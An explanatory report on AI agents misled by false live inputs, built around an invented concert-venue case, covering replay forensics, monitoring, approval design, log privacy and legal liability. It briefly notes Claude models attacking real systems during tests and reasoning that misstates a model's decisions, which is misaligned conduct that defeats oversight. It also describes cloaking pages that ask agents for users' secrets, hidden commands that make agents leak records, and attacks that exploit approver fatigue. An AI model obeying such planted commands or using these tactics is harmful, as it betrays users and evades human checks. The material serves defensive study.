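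This explains the false number but doesn't prove that it caused the closure. The reviewer therefore reruns the agent on the stored context, with the gates and refund system disconnected, and does so several times because a model's answers can vary. If the agent closes the venue in 19 of 20 runs with the original text but in only 1 of 20 with the wind speed corrected, the conversion error almost certainly caused the closure. If it closes the venue just as often with the correct speed, the reviewer should look at the emails, the crowd count and the saved notes.

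The raw item might also have contained 61. In that case, the venue's software worked properly and the reviewer has to ask the reseller and the forecasting service for their own records. A replay should include only what was available at 17:42, because knowing the next morning that the evening was calm makes the decision look more careless than it was.

Replay requires the same model. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the reviewer can test only a successor, whose behaviour is weaker evidence. The reviewer could still compare the raw item with the converted text.

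A model's written reasoning can speed up the search. If the agent wrote that gusts of 61 kilometres an hour exceeded the limit, the reviewer knows which item to examine. The reasoning can also show that the agent believed something found in no input, such as that the warning was part of a drill. But developers report that written reasoning can leave out or misstate what led a model to its decision, so the reviewer should check the reasoning against the record. A wind speed that appears in the reasoning but in none of the stored items probably came from the model itself.

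### Pages that differ for people and agents

A reviewer without a stored copy of what the agent saw might open the cited web page and find different content. The publisher may have corrected the page since, or the server may have sent the two visitors different content, even if they visited a second apart. Fraudsters used this second practice, known as cloaking, long before AI agents existed. *The Chameleon Attack* (2020) describes older versions in which a site varies its content by the time of the visit, the visitor's software or the visitor's network address.

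A site has to recognise agents before it can tailor a page to them. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents to test sites between January and May 2026. They could distinguish all six from people and from one another by their network connections, requests and browser properties, without tracking behaviour over several visits. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also tested six agent frameworks and added the timing of requests and behaviour on the page. Its classifier separated agents, crawlers and people with 100 per cent accuracy, although no single feature was sufficient.

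Both studies used the researchers' own sites. Fayolle and colleagues took their human baseline from their own computers, which are probably less varied than the public's. A busy commercial site might make more mistakes in telling agents from people. But an attacker's site that recognises most agents can still mislead most of them.

Two small tests went on to serve agents different content from what people saw. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built a page of programming documentation that looked normal to people but asked agents for a secret stored on the user's computer. The attack worked on a coding tool with each of the three 2025 models tested. The paper doesn't report how many times each model was tried, so the test shows that the method can work but doesn't give a success rate.

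The other test needed no command. SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a hiring exercise with five fictional candidates. One candidate's page gave AI visitors a more impressive CV than it gave people. Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When it was given the CV that people saw, it scored her 26 and ranked her last. The other four candidates' scores did not change, which suggests that the tailored page caused the difference. SPLX sells AI security products, and it reports only one ranking for each version. Neither test shows how common such pages are.

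When a page shows agents different content from what it shows people, opening the link is no longer a reliable way to check the agent's work. A recruiter who opens it sees a modest CV and may conclude that the agent misjudged it, while one who only confirms that the page exists may trust the score. Neither has seen the version the agent read, so the reviewer should look at the stored copy of that version first.

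A second copy, fetched at the same moment through an ordinary browser on another network, would help to reveal the difference. Comparing fetches is an old way of detecting cloaking. Sites often vary their adverts, language and layout for innocent reasons, so software should compare the facts the agent relied on, such as a price or a wind speed. Paid feeds are harder to test this way because the provider can recognise the venue by its access key, so the second request would have to use a separate account.

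Zychlinski also suggests disguising agents as ordinary visitors. That may not work, since Fayolle and colleagues found that disguises often made agents easier to detect. Disguises would also make it harder for honest site owners to manage machine traffic, which costs them money and may bring no advertising income. Occasional comparison fetches would burden them less than disguising every visit.

### Watching inputs as they arrive

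A record helps after the closure, but live monitoring might prevent it. Zhang and colleagues list signals that software could watch at each stage of an agent's work, and several of these signals are directly relevant to live data.

| Signal | What might raise an alarm | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden characters | The text changes a lot when software removes invisible or unusual characters | A false report in plain text passes |
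| Data turning into instructions | A field that should hold data contains an order | A genuine storm warning may tell people to stay indoors |
| Change of sources | Most of the material suddenly comes from new or unverified sources | A hacked account at a familiar publisher passes |
| Disagreement between formats | Text extracted from an image doesn't match its caption | An attacker can make both false |
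| Slow corrections | An outdated item stays in the agent's memory after someone has corrected it | Nobody may have noticed the error yet |

The paper's thresholds are illustrative, since it is a position paper and tested none of them. For example, it suggests an immediate alert if 80 per cent of retrieved material comes from new or unverified sources. A local emergency could push the venue's agent past that threshold because small neighbourhood sites often report such events first.

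The owner would have to set the monitor's thresholds using data from ordinary days. Suppose the agent receives 5,000 items a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones, causing about 50 false alarms a day. If a harmful item arrives once every ten days and the monitor catches 90 per cent of them, fewer than one alarm in 500 is genuine. Staff who can examine only five alarms a day would need a much stricter threshold, which would miss more harmful items.

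Careful monitoring also takes time, because software often needs a language model to interpret a message. Zhang and colleagues propose running fast fixed rules first and sending only risky or ambiguous items to a model. The robot's text filter worked this way and missed reworded attacks because its rules classed them as clean. Also sending the model a random sample of the "clean" items would give the owner at least a chance of finding such gaps.

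False evidence may have no suspicious features, so Zhang and colleagues suggest extracting its claims and checking them against a trusted collection. This could catch a false statement about last year's weather, but a collection assembled yesterday can't confirm or refute a gas leak reported a minute ago.

Some owners can't install such a monitor because closed products usually don't let outsiders see the full context or where each part came from. Zhang and colleagues call on cloud providers to offer limited access for auditing. Claude Code keeps useful transcripts of its runs, but these don't necessarily preserve each item as it first arrived. A deployer should find out whether a product can export the original items before connecting it to a live feed.

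### What the approver sees

Many deployers rely on a person to approve important actions. The approver may see only a message such as "Gale expected. Close the venue?", which gives the agent's conclusion without its evidence, so anyone who believes a gale is coming will approve.

Hossain and colleagues give an example of an approval request in which every detail looks correct. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Commands hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. The approver can't see the problem without knowing what went into the report.

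The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Each volunteer judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
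| Details, original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

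Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept participants alert, whereas a venue manager might see one unsafe request in several hundred. Even so, participants using the best display approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test without human approvers, the monitor behind the display blocked actions itself, and unsafe effects fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent.

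That monitor gives one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. The last matters for live data because missing evidence should not look like reassurance. An approval request at the venue could read:

- Weather feed: gusts of 61 km/h forecast from 19:00.
- Gauge on the stage roof: 22 km/h at 17:40.
- Second forecasting service: no reply since 16:50.
- Limit for closing: 40 km/h. Time left to decide: 15 minutes.

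This shows the manager that a forecast differs from a current reading and that one source is missing. Both figures may be correct, since the wind could rise by seven o'clock. But the manager now has a reason to call the forecasting service or look at the original item, which would reveal the wrong unit. The request should also group sources that share an origin.

### Why people approve too much

Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept requests with little thought after seeing too many of them. A report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Ashley Zlatinov of Anthropic comparing frequent permission requests to the cookie banners that people dismiss on websites. She suggested always asking users about high-risk actions and letting them choose how to handle some of the others.

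*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request for permission had not made the effect of the action clear. The reports were voluntary, so they can't show how often either happens, but they illustrate why requests have to be understandable as well as rare. One request, for example, was to run a short, routine-looking command that started a script whose contents the user couldn't see.

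A long history of approvals is also poor evidence that someone trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. It notes that one purpose of Claude Code's Auto Mode is to relieve this fatigue, and that the coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve a single action without granting broader permission. Software that learned from the venue manager's past approvals could therefore treat those given in a hurry on a busy Saturday as considered policy.

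Reducing the number of approval requests may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action individually, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

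The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that approved each action. People had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. In the group with rules, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them. The designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why the group with rules blocked less. Setting rules may have made people less careful, but Yan did not test that explanation separately.

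An attacker can exploit these habits. The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind's classification of traps includes attacks on the human supervisor, such as misleading summaries and approval fatigue. A stranger could send the venue fifty harmless requests that need approval and place a harmful one among them. The owner could limit how many requests one sender can trigger and let the agent handle small, reversible actions alone. For a decision about a closure, the manager should have at least one source the agent did not supply, such as a call to the person beside the stage.

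### The privacy cost of a full record

The details that make a record useful to an investigator can also expose the people in it. Berrick (2025) points out in *Minding Mindful Machines* that some agents take screenshots of a user's browser, from which someone could infer intimate details. Even an agent's activity logs may count as personal data under privacy law. At the venue, the record would include the email from the visitor with a broken leg. If a camera counted people at the gates, the record would also include the faces of children and passers-by who never dealt with the company.

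Logs can also expose sensitive data. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI travel agent that books a flight correctly while its logging software stores the customer's full card details in readable form. They recommend measuring how many sensitive fields the software masks before storage, and recording who opens the logs. But if an agent issued a refund because of a name in an email, a reviewer can't replay the decision faithfully once the name is masked. The owner could encrypt the unmasked original and require two people to unlock it for an investigation.

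Deleting records early protects bystanders but can destroy evidence before anyone knows it is needed. In July, Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found incidents dating back to April, and a 30-day limit would have erased the records of the earliest ones. If only hashes are kept, investigators can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but they can't recover a lost email from its hash. Hashes also leave some privacy risk, because someone can work out a short item, such as a phone number, by hashing guesses until one matches.

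Apart from any legal duty to keep logs, the owner could keep records of high-stakes decisions longer than routine data. The full context behind a closure or a large refund might stay in locked storage for a year, while routine emails and camera images are deleted after a few weeks. For the crowd counter, the owner could keep the count and only a small sample of images to test its accuracy. This would lose some evidence of slow or unnoticed failures, but storing every face for a year in case the counter is wrong would burden thousands of people for a small gain in certainty.

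The IAPP quotes Justin Webb, a lawyer at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, as saying that companies must consider whether an opponent in a lawsuit could obtain logs of an agent's reasoning. A company might therefore delete records to protect itself and describe this as protecting privacy. Visitors whose evening the agent ruined have an interest in both privacy and evidence, so the owner should set deletion dates before anything goes wrong and suspend deletion as soon as someone complains.

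## Who is responsible when an agent acts on a bad input

In this invented case, the venue is in the European Union and has sold 4,000 tickets at €40 each for a Saturday concert. At noon, someone uses a stolen password to publish a report on the local news site that gas is leaking beside the venue. The agent reads the report, cancels the concert at 12:04, refunds every ticket and messages the visitors. By 1:00 the gas company has denied the report, but the band has turned back and the visitors have changed their plans.

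The refunds cost the owner €160,000. Visitors lose an average of €30 each on travel they can't cancel, or €120,000 in total, and 60 workers paid by the shift lose €100 each. People other than the owner therefore lose €126,000.

### What each party owed

The person who planted the false report is the main wrongdoer. They had an ordinary duty not to cause harm by lying, and it makes no difference that software read the lie first. But they may be impossible to find, and a teenager who did it as a prank could not repay the losses. The visitors and staff will therefore seek compensation from the other parties.

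The news site owed its readers reasonable security and a quick correction. It is more at fault if an editor used an easily guessed password than if the intruder got past good protection. But it never agreed to control anyone's gates, and a free public source doesn't take on a new duty whenever a stranger connects a machine to it. Météo-France, for example, never agreed to have its thermometer used to settle bets. A company that sells a feed for automatic use has accepted more responsibility, and its contract should set out how it checks and corrects items.

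The model's developer owed the venue good resistance to planted commands, a clear warning that the model can't verify news by itself, and a way to export what the model received. It could not be expected to supply a model that recognises every lie, since a planted report can read just like a genuine one. The developer would bear more of the blame if the report had contained a hidden order to refund all tickets and the model had obeyed it.

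The owner, as deployer, let a single unverified report cancel a concert. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed a common test of carelessness as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. If one in five such reports is false, the expected loss to other people is 0.2 × €126,000, or €25,200. Eight hours remained before the concert, so the precaution was a phone call to the gas company. European courts don't generally apply the formula as such, but they weigh similar considerations.

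The user is the manager on duty, who left the day's decisions to the agent. If the manager saw only "Gas leak reported. Cancel?" and approved the cancellation, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the approval request. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. At a broker such as Robinhood, there is no manager to blame because the customer is both user and deployer.

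### Is there a responsibility gap?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that with some machines it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for what happens. Matthias starts from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies how it will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. For example, someone who lights a candle and uses it properly is responsible if it burns down a house, unless the candle explodes, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

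When a machine keeps learning while in use, it is harder to hold its manufacturer or operator responsible, because neither can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The programmer has passed part of the control over the lift to its surroundings. Matthias thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society must find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility. He notes that when nobody is at fault for an accident, society already spreads the cost through taxes and insurance.

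A live feed gives an agent's surroundings control over what it does, even if the model never learns anything new. In the venue's case a particular stranger used that control, so there is a culprit, unlike in the lift example. The gap in responsibility would be wider if the report had come from someone who had honestly misheard a gas engineer.

The argument depends on what the owner had to be able to predict to be responsible. Anyone could have predicted that a false report would arrive eventually, though not this report on this Saturday. Matthias doesn't think such statistical knowledge settles who is responsible, since knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out errors. This standard seems too strict, because someone who leaves a well uncovered is responsible when a child falls in, even if they couldn't have predicted which child. Matthias also relies on cases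 in which human supervision is impossible or too expensive, but at noon supervision was both possible and affordable.

### Answering for a decision to delegate

A common reply is that people who choose to hand over a decision remain answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give two supporting examples in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the result is random and can't blame the coin. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice.

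Tracing can also clear the driver, for example if somebody secretly tampered with the brakes. The venue's owner can't use the same excuse for the planted report, because drivers rarely have reason to expect sabotage, while anyone who connects an agent to a public feed should know that strangers can put false items into it. The owner is responsible for letting the agent cancel a concert based on an unchecked report, but not for the lie.

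The reply is weaker if the report appears at 19:50, with 4,000 people inside, and the agent sends everyone home at once. A careful human manager would have done the same, so it is hard to blame the owner, though the owner may still have to explain what happened and perhaps pay. "Responsible" can mean deserving blame, having to give an explanation or having to pay, as an insurer does without being to blame. Part of the disagreement about responsibility gaps comes from these different meanings.

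### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn it into two requirements, tracking and tracing, which they also apply to civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. For the facts, the authors adapt a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Applied to the venue, it requires that:

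- if there were no leak, the agent would not conclude that there was one;
- if there were a leak, the agent would conclude that there was one.

The agent was tracking reports of leaks, so a false report led it to conclude that there was a leak. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar fault in an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow behind the wolves. If the agent had called the gas company, its decision would have depended on whether there was a leak. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't demand perfect reliability, and they allow designers to change the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. A comparable change here would be for the gas company to send signed warnings directly to the venue.

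In their version, tracing requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and that others may justly hold them accountable for it. The venue could fail this requirement even if everyone involved is competent. The developer's engineers may know that the model believes plausible news but consider the gates the owner's responsibility, while the owner accepts responsibility for the gates but assumes that the model checks what it reads. On this account, that would leave a real responsibility gap. A misunderstanding between two companies also preceded the July 2026 incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during tests.

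Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are more hopeful than Matthias because they think training and better design can close such a gap before anything goes wrong. Operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. In the venue's case, the owner should have tested the agent with a false report before the season, and the developer should have made that test easy.

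Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good conduct. An owner who knew that the agent acted on hoaxes, and ran it anyway because refunds were cheap, would satisfy both requirements and deserve more blame. The theory also doesn't specify whose reasons the agent should track. The owner may want to avoid a lawsuit, the visitors want to hear the concert, and the staff want to be paid. Still, the theory explains the noon cancellation better than Matthias's argument because it identifies what the owner and the developer could have changed beforehand.

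### People who never agreed to the risk

The ticket-holders probably accepted terms that let the organiser cancel, but few would have thought they were agreeing to a cancellation based on one unverified report. The staff could have lost the work by refusing the arrangement, so they had less choice, and the people who sell food outside the gates had not agreed to anything.

Consent can't be the only test, because drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without asking them. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that people may expose one another to risk without owing compensation when the risks are roughly mutual, as they are between drivers. The food sellers expose the venue's owner to no comparable risk, so Fletcher's view supports compensating them even if the owner was careful. A fast warning protects the sellers in a real leak, which is a good reason to use the agent but doesn't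 settle who should pay when the agent is wrong.

Other people supply the agent's inputs without choosing to. Berrick notes that agents may need to capture data about people and their surroundings, including sensitive information. A passer-by can avoid appearing in the crowd counter's images only by taking another street. The usual discussion of consent doesn't help because it concerns permission requests to users, which the passer-by never sees.

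EU data protection law allows some uses of personal data without consent, for example when an organisation has a legitimate interest that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh. The owner could more easily justify counting heads and deleting the images than identifying faces. The IAPP reports that agents can blur the distinction between a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on its behalf. At the venue the distinction is still fairly clear, because the owner chose the camera and its purpose. That makes the owner the controller, however many decisions the agent makes.

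An agent can also treat people's casual remarks as evidence. Suppose a visitor jokes online that a venue's burrito stand "smells like a gas leak", and the agent treats this as a report of a real leak. The visitor was talking to friends and had no duty to the venue to be accurate. An owner who lets public posts trigger a closure takes on responsibility for interpreting them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains detailed requirements for logging, human oversight and robustness, but only for systems it classes as high-risk.

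| Provision | What it requires | What it leaves open for a misled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, logging | The system can automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | Whether the log must include every input in its original form |
| Article 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it | How much of the agent's evidence the supervisor must see |
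| Article 15(4), robustness | The system is as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in itself or its environment | How many independent sources are enough |
| Article 15(5), cybersecurity | The system resists outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance | Whether believing a plausible lie is a vulnerability |

The European Commission's online copy of Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists attacks that developers should address where appropriate, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A false report of a gas leak could fit those words. But the agent read the report correctly and followed its instructions, so a developer could argue that the model made no mistake. Article 15(4) may fit better, because it covers errors in the environment and suggests backup plans and technical redundancy, such as a second source.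 *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the robustness and cybersecurity requirements as demanding resilience against disruptions to performance, and draws on machine-learning research to examine the difficulty of applying them.

Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control those data. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

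None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by EU product-safety law. For most systems already in use on those dates, the duties will begin only if their design later changes significantly.

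The venue's agent may never come under them. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the listed fields. Running concerts and trading shares are not on the list. An agent that assigned shifts according to workers' behaviour might qualify, because assigning shifts is a use in employment.

The new regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and systems meant only for convenience or efficient service don't qualify. Whether a system counts therefore depends heavily on how the provider describes it. The European Union plans separate AI requirements for machinery, due to apply by 2 August 2028, which could cover a robot like the one Dorzhiev simulated.

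### Who could claim compensation

Even if the AI Act applied, it would not entitle the visitors to compensation, because its requirements are meant to prevent harm. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Most claims against careless deployers therefore depend on national law.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. If a defect and an outsider's act together cause the harm, the outsider's part does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

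The directive would help a visitor who was hurt in a rush for the exits, if the visitor could prove a defect. A model's failure to recognise a convincing lie might not count as one, since a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers lost wages and wasted train fares only if they result from harm such as an injury. It is aimed mainly at manufacturers, so the venue's owner would not normally be liable under it.

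A Canadian ruling comes closer to the visitors' situation. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had booked flights after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but another page on the same site ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, not a separate legal entity, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

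Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false information, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. The venue's visitors could make a similar argument about the message that a gas leak had stopped the concert. The owner could not blame the agent, but could reply that it was not careless to be fooled by a convincing hoax. This reply is weak for the noon cancellation and much stronger for the evacuation at 19:50.

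Nobody had deceived Air Canada's chatbot, so the ruling doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent is deceived. It is also a small-claims decision from British Columbia, with no authority in Europe. But it is useful for deciding how long to keep records. The Civil Resolution Tribunal held a lack of evidence against Air Canada because the airline was best placed to show what the reduced fare would have been and didn't. A court might do the same to an owner who had deleted the record of what the agent read.

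### Laws against the person who planted the input

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids people from spreading information that gives false signals about a share when they know, or should know, that it is false. A lie can break this rule whether a person or a program reads it. Wang and Saxena note that regulators already treat manipulation through social media as a breach of existing rules. Mark Jakob, who wrote the fake Emulex press release in 2000, went to prison for fraud. These rules would in principle protect a trading agent's owner, but they have little bearing on cases outside financial markets, such as a cancelled concert.

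Météo-France relied on a different kind of law when it complained of tampering with an automated data processing system at the Paris airport. Article 323-2 of the French penal code punishes obstructing such a system or distorting its operation with up to five years in prison. If someone only warmed the air around the thermometer, a defence lawyer could argue that the thermometer and the computer both worked correctly. A Chinese court took a broader view in a similar case in 2017. It convicted people in Xi'an of damaging a computer information system because they had distorted the data it collected by blocking an air-quality monitor's intake with cotton yarn.

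In the venue's case, laws against unauthorised access would probably apply because the culprit used a stolen password. If the culprit had instead emailed the lie to the venue's public inbox, which anyone can write to, prosecutors might have had to rely on laws against fraud or false alarms.

None of the rulings described here applied these laws to an AI agent that an outsider had misled. In *Moffatt*, no outsider misled the AI system. The Emulex and Xi'an cases involved false inputs but no AI agent. The Paris investigation concerns a betting site with a fixed rule and has led to no public finding.

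### What voluntary standards ask about inputs

Voluntary standards can influence a court's view of what a careful deployer would have done. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025. "Agent goal hijack", in which planted material redirects an agent, comes first, and "memory and context poisoning" comes sixth. The list advises developers to treat natural-language inputs as untrusted, limit what an agent's tools can do, and require approval for high-impact actions. The last two measures would also limit the damage from false evidence.

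In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still requesting evidence on how to secure agents, and named indirect prompt injection as one of the risks. In February NIST announced an initiative on standards for agents and published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. In the paper, NIST asked how organisations could keep reliable logs of an agent's actions and link each action to a person who authorised it.

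That link would help trace responsibility, but it only identifies who gave the agent its powers. Deployers also need a standard for how much evidence an agent should have before using those powers.

### Should the deployer always pay?

Under strict liability, the owner would pay for the harm whether or not the owner had been careless. One argument for this rule is that visitors would struggle to prove carelessness, because they can't see what the agent read or how the owner configured it. Another is that the owner can buy insurance, include its cost in the ticket price, and try to recover money from the culprit, none of which the visitors and shift workers can easily do.

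Strict liability also affects whether owners use an agent at all. They must pay even for losses that reasonable checks don't prevent, so they have to weigh those losses against the agent's speed and lower wage costs. If they were liable only for carelessness, they could ignore these losses, which would fall on other people.

The rule would sometimes treat agents more harshly than people. If a human manager had cleared the venue at 19:50 because of the same report, the owner would probably not be liable for carelessness. Making the owner pay only when software made the decision could push owners back to human managers, even where those managers make more mistakes. Courts could instead treat the agent like an employee. Employers usually pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. The court would then ask whether a careful person in the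 agent's position would have called the gas company.

Strict liability could also make emergencies more dangerous if it covered only false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that a leak is real, *C* the cost of clearing the venue for a false report, and *H* the harm from staying open during a real leak. Clearing the venue costs less on average when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *C* is €286,000, including the owner's refunds, and *H* is €20 million, the owner should clear the venue once the probability of a leak passes 1.4 per cent. But suppose the owner must pay for every false alarm and expects to pay only a tenth of the harm from a missed leak, because many victims will be unable to prove their claims. The owner then expects to spend least by waiting until the probability passes 12.5 per cent.

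Strict liability should therefore cover injuries from missed warnings at least as fully as losses from false alarms. Liability for financial losses also needs a limit, because one cancelled concert can affect hotels, taxi drivers and restaurants across a town, and an owner can't insure against an unknown number of claims. A workable compromise would make the owner strictly liable for injuries and require a fixed payment to ticket-holders and shift workers after a false cancellation. Everyone else would have to prove carelessness. The fixed payment would be fairer if the owner announced it when selling tickets and hiring staff, so people knew the terms before they spent money on travel or turned down other work.
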